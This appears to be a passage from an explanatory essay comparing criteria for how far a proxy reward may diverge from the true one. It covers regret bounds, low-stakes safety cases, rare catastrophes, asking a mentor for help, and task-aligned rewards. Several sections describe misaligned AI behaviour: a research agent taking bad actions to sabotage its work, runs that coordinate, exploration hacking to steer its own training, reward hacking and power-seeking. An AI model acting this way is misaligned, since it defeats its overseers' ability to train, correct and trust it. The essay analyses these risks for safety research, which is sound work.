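In the formal version, ρ is the most that one decision can change expected utility if the system behaves well afterwards, and k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given one. The goal is to lose no more than a constant times ρk√T over T decisions, compared with an aligned system. If the constant and ρ are both 1 and k is 10, the average loss per decision is at most 0.1 after 10,000 decisions and 0.01 after a million. The guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. It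 has been proved only for convex problems, though Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar from neural networks.

Christiano's argument assumes a perfect objective. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) allows for an objective that lets the system err in a fraction ε of cases. This adds a loss of up to about ρεT, which grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T, and which retraining on the same objective never removes. For a proxy, this lasting loss is its average regret. Proxy B is therefore the best of the three if the stakes are low and training is thorough, because optimising it fully loses nothing.

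Buhl and colleagues apply the low-stakes condition to an AI agent that does research inside a sealed datacentre, which the developers reset after each run. They ask how many bad actions the agent would have to take to sabotage its research, and whether its error rate allows that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and errors are independent. The chance that a run contains enough bad actions for sabotage is about one in nine million if sabotage takes ten, but 63% if it takes only one.

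A low average error rate is not enough if errors cluster. An agent that takes 100 bad actions in one run out of a hundred, and none in the others, also has an error rate of 0.1%, but its chance of sabotage is 1% per run. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails if runs can coordinate, and don't think current techniques support a strong argument of this kind, even when the stakes are low.

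A bad objective can cause harm even when stakes are low, because retraining corrects only the errors that the objective penalizes. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great damage there if people did not understand the steps.

### Rare catastrophes

A policy with a normalised regret of 1% is as good, on average, as a gamble with a 99% chance of the best policy and a 1% chance of the worst, however bad the worst policy is. A worse catastrophe makes ordinary losses look negligible, but a given probability of catastrophe still has the same normalised regret. For example, if z were worth −990 instead of 0, the normalised regret of always choosing y would fall from 10% to 0.1%, while that of a 1% chance of z would stay at 1%.

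The table compares four policies in the running example, with z as the catastrophe.

| Policy | Normalised regret | Average loss in the worst 1% of decisions | Chance of at least one z in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% x, 10% y | 1% | 1 | 0% |
| 99% x, 1% z | 1% | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 99.9% x, 0.1% z | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| Always y | 10% | 1 | 0% |

The first two policies have the same regret, but only the second ever causes a catastrophe. A bound in every state, such as ε-value alignment, would expose a policy that fails in a rare state, but it would not separate these two, because it averages over the policy's possible actions in each state and here there is only one state. A tail bound, which limits the average loss in the worst 1% of decisions, does separate them. But it rates the third policy the same as always choosing y, because a 0.1% chance of z fills only a tenth of the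 tail. Designers have to set the tail at least as narrow as the rarest event they want to exclude.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how often people use the system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that even a very small failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares this with aerospace, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, a target for the safety argument rather than a measured rate. Establishing such a rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

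Normalised regret can also understate the harm of irreversible mistakes. Suppose that choosing z ended all future rewards. An agent that chose z 1% of the time would eventually stop receiving rewards, but with γ = 0.9 its normalised regret would be only about 9%, because discounting gives little weight to the distant future.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply the payoffs from each round instead of adding them. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product is the chance of avoiding it throughout. Suppose an agent runs for T rounds with a 1/√T chance of catastrophe in each. As T grows from 100 to 10,000, the chance per round falls from 10% to 1%, which is an improvement under a criterion based on the average. But the chance of surviving every round falls from about one in 38,000 to practically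 zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require any excess of the agent's overall chance of catastrophe over a trusted mentor's to approach zero as T grows.

An agent cannot achieve this by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates why with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot know in advance which is which. Some definitions of regret miss this problem because they compare the agent only with the best behaviour from its current state. Under these definitions, an agent that has chosen the bad action has no further regret, because its later actions cannot change its reward.

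In both papers, the agent can ask the mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. Both assume that what is right in one situation is nearly right in similar ones, and that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Under these conditions, the 2024 algorithm's added risk of catastrophe approaches zero, and it asks for help less and less often. The 2025 paper extends the approach to agents that must also earn high reward, and proves that their average shortfall compared with the mentor approaches zero. These guarantees depend on the mentor's quality, not on how close a proxy is to the true reward.

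### Telling harm from a missed benefit

Because regret does not distinguish harm from a missed benefit, Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get if events took a course unrelated to their preferences. Formally, this course follows the probability distribution with the shortest description among those independent of the true reward. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

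V ≤ baseline − η · (baseline − orthogonal).

At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the baseline better than an unrelated course of events. In Minecraft, that would mean losing a city that a player had spent a long time building. Marklund and colleagues prefer this reference point to the worst possible value, which in their example is a city made of giant spiders for a designer who fears them, because only a malicious agent would aim for that. They are concerned about an agent that destroys what people value while pursuing something else.

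In one worked example, a grid, people have already moved the world near its best state and keep improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the current state and 3.7 from future improvements, and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with a performance of 3.9 is therefore 0.5-catastrophic. In the running example, if people would earn 8 per step without an agent, always choosing y gives a benefit of 1, despite its regret, but if they would earn 9.5, it causes a harm of 0.5.

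The definition measures the size of harm better than regret does, but it can also miss rare disasters, because performance is an expected value. If an agent on the grid has a 99% chance of achieving 9 and a 1% chance of reducing everything to the orthogonal value, its performance is 8.9. This is above the baseline, so the agent is not catastrophic at any η. To guard against rare disasters, designers would have to apply the threshold to individual outcomes and limit the probability that an outcome falls below it.

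### An optimiser of unknown strength

The case for an ordinal criterion is strongest when nobody can predict how far or in which direction training will go. Skalse and colleagues mention an algorithm that discovered how to make a simulated running robot turn cartwheels, which beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. A designer who had checked only the policies that earlier algorithms found would have missed this one. If a proxy never prefers a policy that is truly worse, switching to an unexpected policy that the proxy prefers cannot lower the true return.

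*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* argues that a safety criterion should be ordinal and should cover all policies. Unpredictable training supports only the second requirement. If training might produce any policy, the criterion should cover them all, but this does not imply that a loss of 0.001 matters as much as a loss of 10. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to pose meaningful safety concerns in practice.

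A purely ordinal criterion also rejects proxies A, B and C once the agent can randomise. The largest permitted loss covers all policies too, but it takes size into account, and it is smallest for proxy A. A is therefore the safest choice if the designers do not know how strong the optimiser is, whereas B was best for low-stakes decisions with thorough training.

The limit needs to cover all pairs of policies, not just single steps of training. An agent with proxy A can move from x to y in ten steps that each lose only 0.1. Every step would pass a limit of 0.2, but the total loss is 1, which shows up when x and y are compared directly. Accumulated loss is also the danger in Christiano's world of many small changes.

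The other reply to the ordinal view is that training will never reach most of the misordered policies. This is plausible for a weak optimiser near a trusted starting point, and criteria based on a stopping rule or a base policy rely on it. It is less convincing for a strong optimiser, which may find behaviour that was once too complex to reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that developers have usually avoided reward hacking so far, but they still recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, and validating the policy before deployment.

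### Narrow tasks and broad values

Skalse and colleagues infer that rewards must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, because under their theorem narrow rewards are hackable relative to those values. They suggest considering alternatives such as imitation learning or explicit constraints, but caution against strong conclusions because their definition is very strict.

A robot whose only reward is the number of dishes it washes shows how much depends on the definition.

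| Behaviour | Dishes washed | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Wash carefully | 10 | 10 |
| Help a neighbour who has fallen | 0 | 50 |
| Wash in a hurry and break an heirloom | 12 | −20 |

Suppose first that the robot cannot wash in a hurry. The narrow reward is hackable because it ranks careful washing above helping the neighbour, but the robot washes carefully and the owner is better off than without it. Regret is also misleading. The robot falls 40 short of the best behaviour, or 80% of the range, only because it does not help the neighbour, which is not what it was bought to do.

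If the robot can also wash in a hurry, the same narrow reward leads to a true value of −20. The reward is hackable in both cases but causes harm only in the second. To tell the cases apart, a designer has to compare the result with a baseline, such as having no robot. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does this if the base policy is to do nothing.

A narrow reward can be acceptable if the agent has no harmful way of scoring higher. This is easier to establish for a dishwasher than for an agent with wide access to money, software or people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result shows how strong optimisation can cause a loss when the reward omits attributes that matter. Skalse and colleagues also cite the argument that agents tend to seek power under most reward functions, which could make even slight errors catastrophic, but they note that nobody has rigorously established this last step.

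### Thresholds for acceptable behaviour

Some safety requirements are thresholds, meaning that a designer may not care which safe policy the agent follows as long as it never follows an unsafe one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes such a task as a set of acceptable deterministic policies. In the strict version, a reward must make every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse. In the looser "range" version, acceptable policies may score differently as long as each one scores higher than every unacceptable policy. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) uses the looser condition to define a task-aligned reward.

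If x and y are acceptable and z is not, proxies A and B are task-aligned but C is not, even though A swaps x and y. If only x is acceptable, only B is task-aligned. The criterion ignores the order and size of differences within the acceptable and unacceptable groups, so a proxy can satisfy it and still fail a test for reversals.

Zhou and Li apply this idea when the designer has only expert demonstrations. Their method keeps many candidate rewards under which the expert does well, and trains a policy to minimise its worst regret across them. If at least one candidate is task-aligned, a policy that ranks high enough under every candidate must be acceptable, because acceptable policies fill the top places under a task-aligned reward. The guarantee fails if no candidate is task-aligned, and designers who don't know the task's true reward cannot easily check whether one is.

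Once the agent can randomise, an exact threshold is as demanding as equivalence, provided it lies strictly between the worst and best true returns. For example, if a policy is acceptable exactly when its true return is at least 9, the acceptable policies lie on one side of a flat surface through the polytope of visit counts. A proxy that separates them from the rest must have a surface of equal return in the same place. All its other surfaces of equal return are parallel to this one, so the proxy ranks every policy as the true reward does.

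Leaving a gap between acceptable and unacceptable policies solves this problem. Suppose policies with a true return of at least 9.5 are acceptable, those below 7 are unacceptable, and the designer is indifferent about the rest. Every acceptable policy scores at least 8.55 under proxy A, and every unacceptable one scores below 7.78, so A passes. Proxy B fails because an even mixture of x and y is acceptable but scores 5.5, while a mixture of 69% x and 31% z is unacceptable but scores 6.9. In general, a proxy passes whenever its largest permitted loss is no larger than the gap.

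A threshold can also be stated as a logical condition, such as "the agent eventually reaches state A". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, for deterministic policies in deterministic environments, such conditions can only divide policies into two classes. This can separate safe policies from unsafe ones, but when no fully safe policy is available, it cannot rank a minor violation above a serious one.

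For some sets of acceptable policies, no reward makes exactly those policies optimal. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses. In a simpler case, an agent has two states and two actions, and must take a different action in each state. If both ways of doing this are optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both states is optimal too.

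Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from them in a single state, and searches for the reward with the widest margin between the two groups. They tested random environments with a few states and actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sampled sets of acceptable policies had no suitable reward. Such sets became more common as the acceptable policies grew more varied.

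### One true reward, faithfully pursued

When no scalar reward can express a task, there is no true scalar reward to compare a proxy with. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a multidimensional reward can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. But the criteria for comparing proxies assume a scalar reward.

A single reward can also hide conflicts between people. Suppose that 90% of people value x, y and z at 10, 9 and 0, while the other 10% value them at 0, 9 and 10. The average values are 9, 9 and 1. If designers treat these averages as the true reward, x and y are equally good, and no criterion based on that reward can distinguish them. Yet everyone values y at 9, while a tenth of the people value x at 0. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) raises the same concern about current evaluations, in which a high average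 score can hide harm to minorities. The paper also argues that a single objective forces a trade-off between helpfulness and safety, so models often refuse too much or comply when they should not.

A system trained on a perfect reward may still fail to pursue it. Buhl and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification, in which the objective is wrong, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the system fails to follow the intended objective in new situations. Suppose an agent trains on the exact true reward, but x is always first in its list of options. It may learn to choose the first option, and later choose z when z comes first. The reward has no reversals and is at zero distance from the true reward, so it would pass every test of the objective. ε-value alignment can detect the failure because it applies to the trained policy, but only if the states it covers include the new list.

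A capable system might also influence what it learns. Buhl and colleagues describe exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain highly rewarded strategies so that training does not reinforce them, and a better proxy would not prevent this.

Christiano chose the low-stakes setting partly to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of making a system pursue it reliably. When the stakes are low, developers can retrain a system that behaves badly in new situations. But the first mistake may be irreversible when the stakes are high, so developers need evidence before deployment of how the system will behave in such situations.
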